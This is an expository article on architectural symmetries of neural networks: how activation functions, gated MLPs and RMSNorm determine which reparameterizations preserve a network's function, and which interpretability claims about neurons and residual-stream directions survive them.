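# Architectural symmetries of neural network representations and what they allow us to say about individual directions

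## Hidden representations, directions and changes that leave the function the same

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. An architectural symmetry is a change to the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) that alters some activations but leaves the output the same for every input. These symmetries matter when interpreting a network's internals because a statement about activations can be true for one set of weights and false for another that computes the same function.

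The activations of a layer between input and output form a vector, the hidden representation of that input. If the layer has n units, the vector is a point in an n-dimensional activation space. Each unit has its own coordinate axis, and the computer stores the vector as coordinates along these native axes. A direction is any line through the origin, whether or not it lies along an axis. Interpretability researchers propose that particular directions carry features, which are properties of the input that they claim the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a curve. "Neuron 12 responds to curves" is a proposal of this kind in which the direction is axis 12.

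Much of the interpretability work of the 2010s looked only at the axes, interpreting networks one neuron at a time. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists several such studies and cites two findings about other directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that many other projections of the hidden activations also look semantically coherent, but Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that vectors close to the axes match human concepts better than random vectors do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be "very convenient" if single neurons corresponded to clean features. Later methods mostly drop that assumption and work with directions that need not lie along an axis. Researchers train probes, which are linear readouts, to predict a property from activations.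 They add steering vectors to activations to change behaviour, and they use sparse autoencoders to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions.

Both styles of work need information they lack about which changes of coordinates leave the network's function the same. Someone who studies neurons needs a reason to prefer the native axes to the infinitely many other sets of axes for the same space, and anyone reporting the angle between two directions needs to know whether such a change of coordinates would change the angle.

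### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. The outline below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that established much of the vocabulary.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding, a matrix W_E, assigns each token a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No computation happens in the stream itself. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to obtain its input, computes a result from that input, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it back to the stream.

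A normalisation layer usually sits between the stream and the layer that uses it. Layer normalisation, the variant in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor (the gain) and adds a learned bias.

Attention heads move information between token positions. From the stream vector x at each position, a head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. These are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 dimensions, and the space they occupy is called head space. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the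 product to the stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to produce a wider layer, typically with four times as many units, applies a nonlinear activation function to each unit, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The units in the wider layer are usually called the neurons of a language model. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and at the end the unembedding, a matrix W_U, converts the last stream vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

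Researchers can take activations at any of these places, and the exact place is the reading point. Any claim has to include the reading point, because the same change of weights can transform a head's keys while leaving the residual stream unchanged.

### A rotation that changes every unit and no output

A network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no activation function is enough to show how such a change works. Its hidden vector is h = W₁x and its output is y = W₂h. Let W₁ have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let W₂ be the row (3, 1). Unit 1 then carries 2x₁, unit 2 carries x₂, and the output is 6x₁ + x₂. If x₁ measures some property X, the statement "unit 1 detects X" is as true as a statement of this kind can be, because unit 1 depends only on x₁.

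Let R be the rotation by 90 degrees that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). If we replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂R⁻¹, the output is W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same as before. On the input (1, 4), the hidden vector changes from (2, 4) to (−4, 2) and the readout weights change from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), but the output is still 10. The hidden unit that depends on x₁ alone is now the second one, so "unit 1 detects X" has become "unit 2 detects X", although the two networks behave identically.

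Other matrices do more damage to the original statement:

| Change to the hidden layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x₁ | x₂ | (3, 1) | 6x₁ + x₂ |
| Rotation by 90° | −x₂ | 2x₁ | (−1, 3) | 6x₁ + x₂ |
| Rotation by 45° | (2x₁ − x₂)/√2 | (2x₁ + x₂)/√2 | (√2, 2√2) | 6x₁ + x₂ |
| Doubling of unit 1 | 4x₁ | x₂ | (1.5, 1) | 6x₁ + x₂ |

After the 45-degree rotation, neither unit detects X, and the effect of x₁ lies along the diagonal between their axes. Doubling unit 1 changes the angles between hidden vectors, which the rotations do not. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, −2) originally have the hidden vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are at a right angle. After unit 1 is doubled, these become (4, 2) and (4, −2), which are about 53 degrees apart.

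The same freedom exists with more than two units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), shows that in a two-layer linear network with biases, the change W₁ → gW₁, b₁ → gb₁, W₂ → W₂g⁻¹ preserves the function for any invertible matrix g. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much hidden representations can vary when the only requirement is the lowest possible error on the training data. For a linear network that had to link items to positions in a hierarchy, they found optimal weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. Additional requirements reduce this freedom. The optimal solutions with the smallest weights differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same pattern of similarities between items. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights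 also favours representations that reflect the task, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

### Group, orbit, invariant, equivariant

Applying R repeatedly gives rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Applying any two of these in succession gives one of the four, the rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and each rotation has an inverse among the four that undoes it. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group. (The formal definition also requires associativity, which always holds for transformations applied one after another.) All rotations and reflections of an n-dimensional space form the orthogonal group, and all invertible n × n matrices form the general linear group, which contains the orthogonal group. The symmetry group at a given reading point is the set of transformations of the activations there that function-preserving changes can produce.

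The orbit of an object is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Under the quarter turns, the orbit of the hidden vector (2, 4) is (2, 4), (−4, 2), (−2, −4) and (4, −2). The weights also have an orbit of four settings, which all compute 6x₁ + x₂.

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value at every point of the orbit. The length of a hidden vector and the angle between two hidden vectors are invariant under rotations, but doubling unit 1 changes both. A larger group leaves fewer invariants. If the group contains every invertible matrix, the remaining invariants include, for example, whether two hidden vectors lie on one line through the origin and how many dimensions a set of them spans.

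Directions are seldom invariant, and they do not need to be. The procedure that finds them should be equivariant, meaning that transforming the activations and then computing gives the same result as computing first and transforming the result. One such procedure takes the mean hidden vector of inputs that have property X and subtracts the mean of those that lack it. If a matrix g transforms every hidden vector, it transforms this difference in the same way. The rule "report the axis of the unit that responds most strongly to X" is equivariant under quarter turns, since it returns axis 1 before the turn and axis 2 after it. It is not equivariant under a 45-degree turn, because the old axis 1 becomes a diagonal and the rule can return only axes.

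### What a function-preserving change can show

A quantity describes a network's parameters, not the function they compute, if it can change while the function stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state this rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. It holds because such a quantity takes different values at two settings of the weights that compute the same function, so the function alone cannot determine it.

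Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, independently arrives at the same criterion and applies it in an experiment. Because the input and output both stay fixed, any change in a statistic must come from the choice of hidden coordinates. Karasan tested parallel analysis, a way to decide how many components of a set of activations stand out from noise. It compares the original data with a version in which the values within each coordinate have been shuffled. This shuffled reference depends on the coordinate axes even where the quantity being compared does not. Across five language models, function-preserving changes flipped the decisions of a classifier built on this count at a median rate of 0.26, while repeating the shuffle with a new random seed flipped none of 1,200 decisions. In a version of the test designed to isolate the cause,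 the number of selected components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Rotation-invariant scores did not change and separated the two classes about as well, so coordinate dependence gave no advantage in this application. Karasan also cites a 2017 precedent in which Dinh and colleagues used a function-preserving rescaling to change the measured sharpness of a minimum (how steeply the training error rises around it) without affecting how well the network generalises.

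Yao and colleagues concede that training returns one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. An engineer who monitors a single deployed model with a single probe may need only a fact about its parameters. But they argue that a paper attributing the geometry to something more general, such as the function or language models as a class, needs evidence that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, and that such evidence is rare.

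A claim that fails the rule is not about the function, but passing does not show that a claim is about anything important. If W₂ in the example were (3, 0), x₂ would have no effect on the output, yet a linear readout could still recover it from the hidden layer under every invertible change of coordinates.

These symmetries are different from symmetries of the data, which are more familiar in machine learning. For example, a photograph of a cat shifted slightly to the left is still a photograph of a cat, and standard convolutional networks have this fact about images built into their design. That shift changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, whereas a function-preserving change alters the weights for the same input and exists whether or not the data have any symmetry. Neither kind of symmetry determines the other. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a study of transformers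 that classify new items from examples in their input, points out that a network can carry out an algorithm that respects every symmetry of its task while encoding the intermediate results in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer.

### Privileged bases

The size of the symmetry group depends on what stands between the matrices. If we insert a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, into the two-unit example, the original network still gives 10 on the input (1, 4), but the rotated one turns (−4, 2) into (0, 2) and gives 6. According to *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026), exact continuous symmetries in a transformer belong to specific linear parts, notably inside attention heads, and layer normalisation and biases restrict them.

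Axes that stand out in this way are usually called a privileged basis, where a basis is a set of axes for the whole space. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in their 2021 framework for cases where some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. They count token vectors, attention patterns, MLP activations and the final scores over the vocabulary as having a privileged basis. They argue that the residual stream has none, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. (They set layer normalisation aside here.) They also count queries, keys and values as having none. They conclude that it makes little sense to look for the "neurons" of the residual stream.

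That definition combines an algebraic claim with a prediction about training. We can tell from the architecture whether a rotation preserves the function. The prediction that features won't favour the axes can fail even in a network whose algebra permits every rotation, and the residual stream is the known case. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from Tim Dettmers's observation that in large transformers certain coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each, and such spikes should hardly occur. Something in the model or its training therefore breaks the symmetry, and "privileged basis" now covers axes that training favours as well as those that the architecture singles out.

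## Elementwise activation functions and the meaning of single neurons

With a ReLU in the two-unit example, the quarter turn no longer preserved the output. A different readout matrix might restore the original output, so we need to know which changes before an activation function have an equivalent change after it. Godfrey and colleagues worked this out for the common activation functions.

### The intertwiner group

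Suppose a layer computes the pre-activations z = Wx + b and applies an activation function σ to each one separately, giving the hidden vector h = σ(z). Replacing W by AW and b by Ab, for some invertible matrix A, changes the pre-activations to Az. If some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, then multiplying the next layer's weights on the right by B⁻¹ undoes this change. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ.

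A determines B whenever σ(I) has an inverse, where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on each entry. If z is the vector with a one in position j and zeros elsewhere, Az is column j of A. Substituting this z into σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every j gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), so B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹.

To find the possible A, take row i of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) and differentiate it with respect to z_j:

σ′(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_in z_n) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j)

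Suppose row i had two non-zero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we hold z_j fixed and vary z_k, the right side stays the same, but the left side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function is not constant. So each row of A has only one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns. A can therefore only reorder the units and multiply each by a number. The argument covers any σ that is nonlinear and differentiable except at finitely many points, so no such activation function permits a rotation that mixes units.

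It remains to ask, for a single unit, which factors λ make σ(λz) a fixed multiple of σ(z). The answers of Godfrey and colleagues are:

| Activation function | Permitted A (before σ) | Matching B (after σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | Any invertible matrix | A |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Reordering, with a positive factor per unit | A |
| Sigmoid | Reordering only | A |
| GELU | Reordering only | A |
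| Gaussian bump, e^(−z²/2) | Reordering, with a sign per unit | The reordering without the signs |
| Power, z^d | Reordering, with any non-zero factor per unit | The same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |

For ReLU, max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z) holds for every positive λ and fails for every negative one. The sigmoid levels off at 1 for large z, and rescaling z doesn't change that limit, so the same identity holds only for λ = 1. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It resembles ReLU but differs near zero, so scaling its input by λ ≠ 1 doesn't exactly scale its output by λ. The failure is fairly mild for normally distributed inputs, where the typical error from treating GELU as rescalable approaches 0.127λ when λ is large.

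Some function-preserving changes lie outside the intertwiner group. For a sigmoid, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so one can negate a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and add the old outgoing weights to the next layer's bias. The group's definition excludes this change because B is a matrix and cannot add a constant. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also describes changes that depend on redundant neurons. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and it can be split between them in any way. In some networks without redundancy, the known list of changes is complete. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Sussmann for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which says that if no unit is superfluous, the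 function determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. Failing under the intertwiner group is therefore enough to rule out a claim about a neuron, but a claim that passes might still fail under a change outside the group.

### Coordinate rays

Rotations fail for ReLU because they move points into and out of the region where the hidden vector is zero. With two units, this region is the lower-left quadrant of the plane, where neither pre-activation is positive. The quarter turn sends (0, −1), which lies on the edge of that quadrant, to (1, 0). The original layer outputs (0, 0) there and the rotated layer outputs (1, 0), and no matrix B maps the zero vector to (1, 0). The rotated layer also loses information, because the turn sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which ReLU maps to zero. No readout can therefore repair the rotated network. A 45-degree turn also fails at (0, −1), which it sends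 to about (0.71, −0.71), making the first unit active.

An invertible matrix that maps the quadrant onto itself must map edges to edges. It can swap the two axes and stretch each of them. Godfrey and colleagues prove more generally that the ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of coordinate rays to itself. A coordinate ray is the half-line from the origin along the positive side of one axis.

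Their theorem also has a converse: any finite set of rays that the whole group preserves must lie along the axes, on the positive or negative side. For example, multiplying the first unit by a positive number t sends the diagonal ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (t, 1). This is a different ray for every t, so a finite set cannot contain them all. One could therefore recover the native axes of a ReLU layer from its symmetry group without knowing how the computer stores the activations. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this might justify interpreting networks one unit at a time. It does justify treating a unit's axis as well defined, which it would not be in a linear layer.

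The intertwiner group of GELU contains only permutations. These leave the diagonal ray in place, so the group does not pick out the axes in the way ReLU's does. However, more quantities are invariant under it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) points out that permutations preserve the distances and angles between hidden vectors. The angle between two hidden vectors is therefore invariant for GELU but not for ReLU, where doubling one unit can change it.

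### How adjacent layers absorb the change

In a deeper network, each hidden layer i can have its own matrix A_i from the group and a matching matrix B_i. The layer's new weights are A_i W_i B_(i−1)⁻¹ and its new bias is A_i b_i. Godfrey and colleagues show that the hidden vector at layer i then becomes B_i h_i, and that the rest of the network first multiplies its input by B_i⁻¹, so the output stays the same. In the two-unit ReLU network, we can double unit 1 and then swap the units. The rows of W₁ change from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (4, 0), and the readout changes from (3, 1) to (1, 1.5). On the input (1, 4), the hidden vector is now (4, 4), and the output is 4 + 6 = 10 as before.

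Godfrey and colleagues compared the effects of ReLU group elements and rotations on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights of one layer with either a random element of the group or a random orthogonal matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. This training largely compensated for the group elements, which the algebra permits, but the network lost much more accuracy after a rotation.

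Residual connections restrict these symmetries further, because they add a block's input h to its output g(h). If a change of weights multiplies the input by A and the output by A′, the sum becomes Ah + A′g(h), which is in general a single transformation of h + g(h) only if A = A′. All layers joined by residual connections must therefore share one matrix. In a transformer, every attention and MLP layer adds to the same residual stream, so the same matrix must apply to the stream at every depth.

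The neurons of an MLP sit inside a block, so one can reorder them without changing the residual stream or any other MLP. Sweeney shows that reordering neurons and relabelling the stream's coordinates act on different sides of the weight matrices, and that relabelling the coordinates leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. The rest of the network is not a function of these neurons alone, because later layers also receive what the residual connection carries around the block.

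### Gated neurons

Language models such as Llama and Qwen replace the plain MLP with a gated one, usually the variant called SwiGLU. Each neuron has a gate vector g and an up vector u, which both read from the normalised stream vector x, and a down vector d, which it writes to the stream. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

and it adds a·d to the stream. SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth relative of ReLU.

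Replacing u with cu and d with d/c, for any nonzero c, changes the activation from a to ca but does not change what the neuron adds, since ca·d/c = a·d. Because u enters the formula linearly, c can be negative. For example, if the gate input g·x is 2 and the up input u·x is 3, setting c = −1 changes the activation from about 5.3 to about −5.3 and reverses the down vector.

The gate has no sign-flip or rescaling symmetry. SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and SiLU(−2) about −0.24, and no fixed factor relates SiLU(z) to SiLU(−z) for all z. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that the gate has no symmetry under positive rescaling either, and that a SwiGLU layer has as many scale freedoms as a ReLU layer of the same width, though they act on a different pair of matrices. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that neurons can still be reordered if each neuron's gate, up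 and down weights move together, and confirms that the layer has no general rotational freedom.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, state the sign symmetry as one of three basic properties of gated neurons, and Sweeney proves it. A plain ReLU, GELU or SiLU neuron lacks this symmetry because the activation function acts directly on the number whose sign would be reversed.

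Suppose a researcher finds that a gated neuron has large positive activations on French text and reports it as "positive for French". An equivalent network has a neuron with large negative activations on the same text, so the sign in the report is a convention. The researcher can remove the ambiguity by including the effect of the output weights. The claim "on French text, this neuron adds a vector that raises the scores of French words" is true in both networks. Claims about the gate alone don't have this ambiguity, because if French text opens the gate in one network, it opens it to the same degree in every network that these changes can produce.

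The sign is arbitrary in training as well as in the algebra. Standard initialisation draws weights from a distribution symmetric around zero, and flipping u and d together at the start flips them at every later step of gradient descent, so a training run is equally likely to end with either sign. But weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does break the scale symmetry, as Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge. Among the equivalent choices of c, the sum of the squared lengths of cu and d/c is smallest when the two vectors are equally long, which determines the size of c but not its sign.

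Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons in a way that respects the symmetry. They compute the cosine between a neuron's up and down vectors, which is the same for every c because c flips both vectors or neither. For the gate and down vectors, they use only the absolute value of the cosine, since flipping the down vector reverses its sign. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine between its up and down vectors is near 1, because it detects a direction and adds more of it to the stream. If that cosine is near −1, they call it a depletion neuron, because it removes the direction it detects. In all 12 language models they examined, the median of this cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. However, their description leaves out the gains of the normalisation layers, and moving a gain into the up vector would change the cosine without changing the function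 the network computes.

### Which claims about a neuron survive

The table applies the freedoms derived above to claims about one neuron in a transformer MLP.

| Claim | GELU | ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is neuron 512" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "It ranks input P above input Q" | Survives | Survives | Survives up to reversal of the whole ranking |
| "Its activation on P is positive" | Survives | Survives | Fails |
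| "On P it is more active than neuron 7" | Survives, with both neurons relabelled | Fails | Fails |
| "On P it adds this vector to the stream" | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| "Setting it to zero has this effect" | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| "Setting it to 10 has this effect" | Survives | Fails | Fails |

A neuron's index identifies it only within one stored copy of the weights. According to Klabunde and colleagues, researchers who compare networks usually treat neuron indices as arbitrary, and most measures of similarity between representations ignore neuron order. Interpretability papers sometimes publish indices, for example of "knowledge neurons", MLP units that researchers link to particular facts. Sweeney tested several methods that report such lists by applying exact relabellings to the models, including a reordering of MLP neurons in the language model BERT. The models'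 behaviour stayed the same up to rounding error. None of the published indices still matched, but they agreed again once Sweeney mapped them back through the relabelling. The neuron itself remains identifiable after relabelling by its incoming and outgoing weights, provided that its function is not split with a redundant copy.

The ranking of inputs matters because researchers often interpret a neuron from the texts that activate it most. For a SwiGLU neuron, a sign flip can swap the top and bottom of this ranking without changing what the network computes, so neither end is more meaningful than the other. Someone who reads only the most positive examples sees one half of the neuron's behaviour, and which half they see depends on chance in training.

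Magnitudes are the most likely source of error, because a function-preserving change to a ReLU or SwiGLU layer can reverse the order of two neurons' activations, such as 8 and 2. One remedy is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean over a batch of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to remove the scale freedom before comparing networks. "Six standard deviations above its mean" is then a stable claim about a ReLU neuron, although it depends on the batch. For a SwiGLU neuron, "above" still means only "on one side of". Standardising also discards how much the neuron matters to the output. Multiplying the size of the activation by the length of the down vector keeps that information. The product is the size of what the neuron adds to the stream, and c cancels.

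Rescaling also affects gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling a SwiGLU neuron changes the gradients of its up and down weights by reciprocal factors, so a list of the "most important" neurons by gradient size can change while the function stays the same. The product of a neuron's activation and the gradient with respect to that activation does not change, because rescaling multiplies the activation by some factor c and divides the gradient by c.

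### A privileged axis with several meanings

The algebra determines which axes are special, but not what they represent. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is large for French text and x₂ is large for legal text, responds to two unrelated properties. Its axis is still as privileged as any other in a ReLU layer. Rescaling or relabelling the unit doesn't stop it from responding to both properties. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

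A direction between the axes can also have a clear meaning. Let x be a signed quantity, positive for praise and negative for blame. A ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so a layer might store x in two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first is active only for praise and the second only for blame. Their difference is x, so a readout along the direction (1, −1) recovers the whole scale. Gerstner and Schütze cite Millidge and Black (2022), who decomposed the weight matrices of language models and often found interpretable directions that matched no single neuron. They also cite a middle position from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who argued that features correspond to small combinations of neurons, sometimes just one.

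Large networks can be expected to have mixed neurons if the superposition hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which cannot all be axes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest superposition as one possible reason why reordering and rescaling alone do not fully match the neurons of separately trained networks. They also offer a thought experiment about depth. If every unit in one layer carries the same number of features, and each unit in the next layer adds two of those units together, the number of features per unit doubles. This remains speculation. In a separate test of whether the axes are meaningful, they rotated the hidden layers of image networks and counted how many units still matched a human concept.

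## Normalisation layers and rotations of the residual stream

The axes of an MLP layer are special because an activation function acts on each unit separately. No such function acts on a transformer's residual stream, which each layer reads through one matrix and writes to through another. The argument that we could rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour therefore seems to extend to any invertible matrix M. If we multiply the embedding and every writing matrix by M on the left, and every reading matrix by M⁻¹ on the right, the stream vector x becomes Mx at every depth, each layer still receives M⁻¹Mx = x, and the output stays the same. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that angles between directions in the stream would then be as arbitrary as the coordinates, since M can stretch and shear as well as rotate.

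But this argument leaves out the nonlinear normalisation layer between the stream and each reading matrix. M⁻¹ can cancel M only if applying M before normalisation gives the same result as applying it after.

### Which matrices pass through RMSNorm

Many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation). Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of layer normalisation (LayerNorm). They guessed that subtracting the mean contributes little and left that step out. Their models performed about as well as with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. Leaving the gain aside for the moment, the formula is

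RMSNorm(x) = x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d. The output therefore points the same way as x and always has length √d.

An orthogonal map Q preserves length, so RMS(Qx) = RMS(x) and RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). Rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. For example, x = (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so RMSNorm maps it to (0.85, 1.13). The quarter turn from the two-unit example changes x to (−4, 3), which RMSNorm maps to (−1.13, 0.85), the same quarter turn applied to the original output.

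A reading matrix can't undo a stretch of one coordinate after RMSNorm. For example, doubling the first coordinate changes (3, 4) to (6, 4), which is 1.44 times as long, and (4, 3) to (8, 3), which is 1.71 times as long. RMSNorm divides out these factors, so to undo the stretch, the matrix would have to multiply by 1.44 for the first input and 1.71 for the second, which a fixed matrix can't do.

Murphy and Brostow prove that this failure occurs for every invertible matrix M that isn't a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant. Suppose some fixed matrix T satisfies RMSNorm(Mx) = T·RMSNorm(x) for every nonzero x. Multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ shows that M⁻¹T sends every nonzero x to (‖x‖/‖Mx‖)x, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A linear map that sends every vector to a multiple of itself must use the same multiple for all vectors. So M changes every length by the same factor c, which makes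 it a rotation or reflection multiplied by c.

LayerNorm does not commute with a quarter turn. It subtracts the mean of (3, 4), which is 3.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.5, to give (−1, 1). The rotated vector (−4, 3) also gives (−1, 1), but rotating the original output gives (−1, −1). No later matrix can correct this, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) normally give different outputs, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), but both give (−1, 1) if they are rotated first. Subtracting the mean removes the component along the all-ones direction, here the diagonal through (1, 1), and the turn moves the difference between the two inputs onto that diagonal.

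### Folding gains and means into the weights

The learned gain stops even RMSNorm from commuting with rotations. Suppose the gain is (1, 2) and the next matrix has a single row, (2, 1). For x = (3, 4), normalisation gives (0.85, 1.13), the gain turns this into (0.85, 2.26), and multiplying by the row gives 3.96. If we rotate the stream and the row by a quarter turn but leave the gain unchanged, the result is 4.53.

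Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, remove the obstacle by moving all the linear parts of the normaliser into neighbouring matrices. Their construction works for a pre-norm transformer, in which each layer normalises its own copy of the stream and the stream itself continues unnormalised. Most current language models have this design. The steps are:

1. Multiply each column of the reading matrix W by the gain for that coordinate, and set the gain to one. If diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, W becomes W·diag(g).
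2. If the normaliser adds a bias β, add Wβ to the bias of the reading layer, and set β to zero.
3. For LayerNorm, subtract the mean before anything enters the stream. The matrix P = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones, subtracts from a vector the average of its coordinates. Multiply the embedding and every writing matrix by P.
4. Replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Every stream vector now has mean zero, so its standard deviation equals its root mean square and the two normalisers agree.

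None of these steps changes the output. Once they are complete, a rotation Q goes in as follows.

| Weights | After folding | After folding and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | P·W_E | Q·P·W_E |
| Matrix W that reads the stream, including the unembedding | W·diag(g) | W·diag(g)·Qᵀ |
| Bias b of a reading layer | b + Wβ | b + Wβ |
| Matrix W_out that writes to the stream | P·W_out | Q·P·W_out |
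| Bias b_out of a writing layer | P·b_out | Q·P·b_out |

For a model that already uses RMSNorm, P and β drop out. In the numerical example, folding changes the row (2, 1) to (2, 2), and the quarter turn then changes it to (−2, 2). The dot product of this row with (−1.13, 0.85) is again 3.96.

Following one input through the whole network shows that it computes the same function. The embedding produces Qx instead of x. RMSNorm then produces Q·RMSNorm(x), and the Qᵀ in the reading matrix cancels the Q, so every query, key, value and MLP neuron has the same value as before. The writing matrix adds Qz instead of z, so the new stream vector is Q(x + z), and the next layer starts from there. At the end, the unembedding cancels Q. Ashkboos and colleagues call this property computational invariance. The symmetry group of the stream therefore includes the whole orthogonal group, which for a stream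 with 4,096 coordinates allows more than eight million independent rotations.

*SliceGPT* uses this construction to compress models. It rotates the stream so that its coordinates follow the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variation. The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, so only the deletion affects accuracy. The language models Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on standard tasks after losing up to a quarter of their parameters, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%.

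*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rotational freedom to store activations with only 4 bits per number. The outliers that Dettmers observed, which are stream coordinates with very large values, make low-precision storage inaccurate. Multiplying the stream by a random rotation matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude spreads each outlier over all the coordinates. In Llama-2 7B, this removes the outliers visible in the original activations. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though a particular coordinate of the stream, say 1,415, is enormous in only one of them.

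Someone who sees only a model's outputs cannot tell which rotation of the residual stream it uses. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) states this as an impossibility lemma. Training loss depends only on outputs, so it is also the same for every rotation. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) counts these rotations among the symmetries of the loss, although standard optimisers do not respect them.

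### Angles survive and absolute lengths do not

RMSNorm also gives the same output when its input is multiplied by any positive constant c, because RMS(cx) = c·RMS(x). So if we multiply the embedding and everything the layers add to the residual stream by the same c, each layer still receives the same normalised vectors.

This second freedom is only approximate. Implementations add a small constant, often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, to the mean square before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero. Murphy and Brostow note that, strictly, this constant fixes c at 1. The effect is tiny for stream vectors of ordinary size. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, doubling (3, 4) changes the normalised vector by about three parts in ten million. The effect grows if c is small enough to bring the mean square close to the constant. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy from Symmetry* that rotations remain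 an exact symmetry of RMSNorm with the constant included, when all coordinates share a single gain.

A measurement of the residual stream describes the function only if both rotation and rescaling leave it unchanged. The value of a single coordinate fails this test because rotation can change it. Rotation preserves the length of a stream vector and the distance between two of them, but rescaling does not, so an activation's length of 80 is a property of one set of weights. Both changes preserve the ratio of two activations' lengths and the angle between them, measured about the origin. The origin is fixed because adding the same vector to every activation would change the activations' directions, and the layers' outputs depend on those directions.

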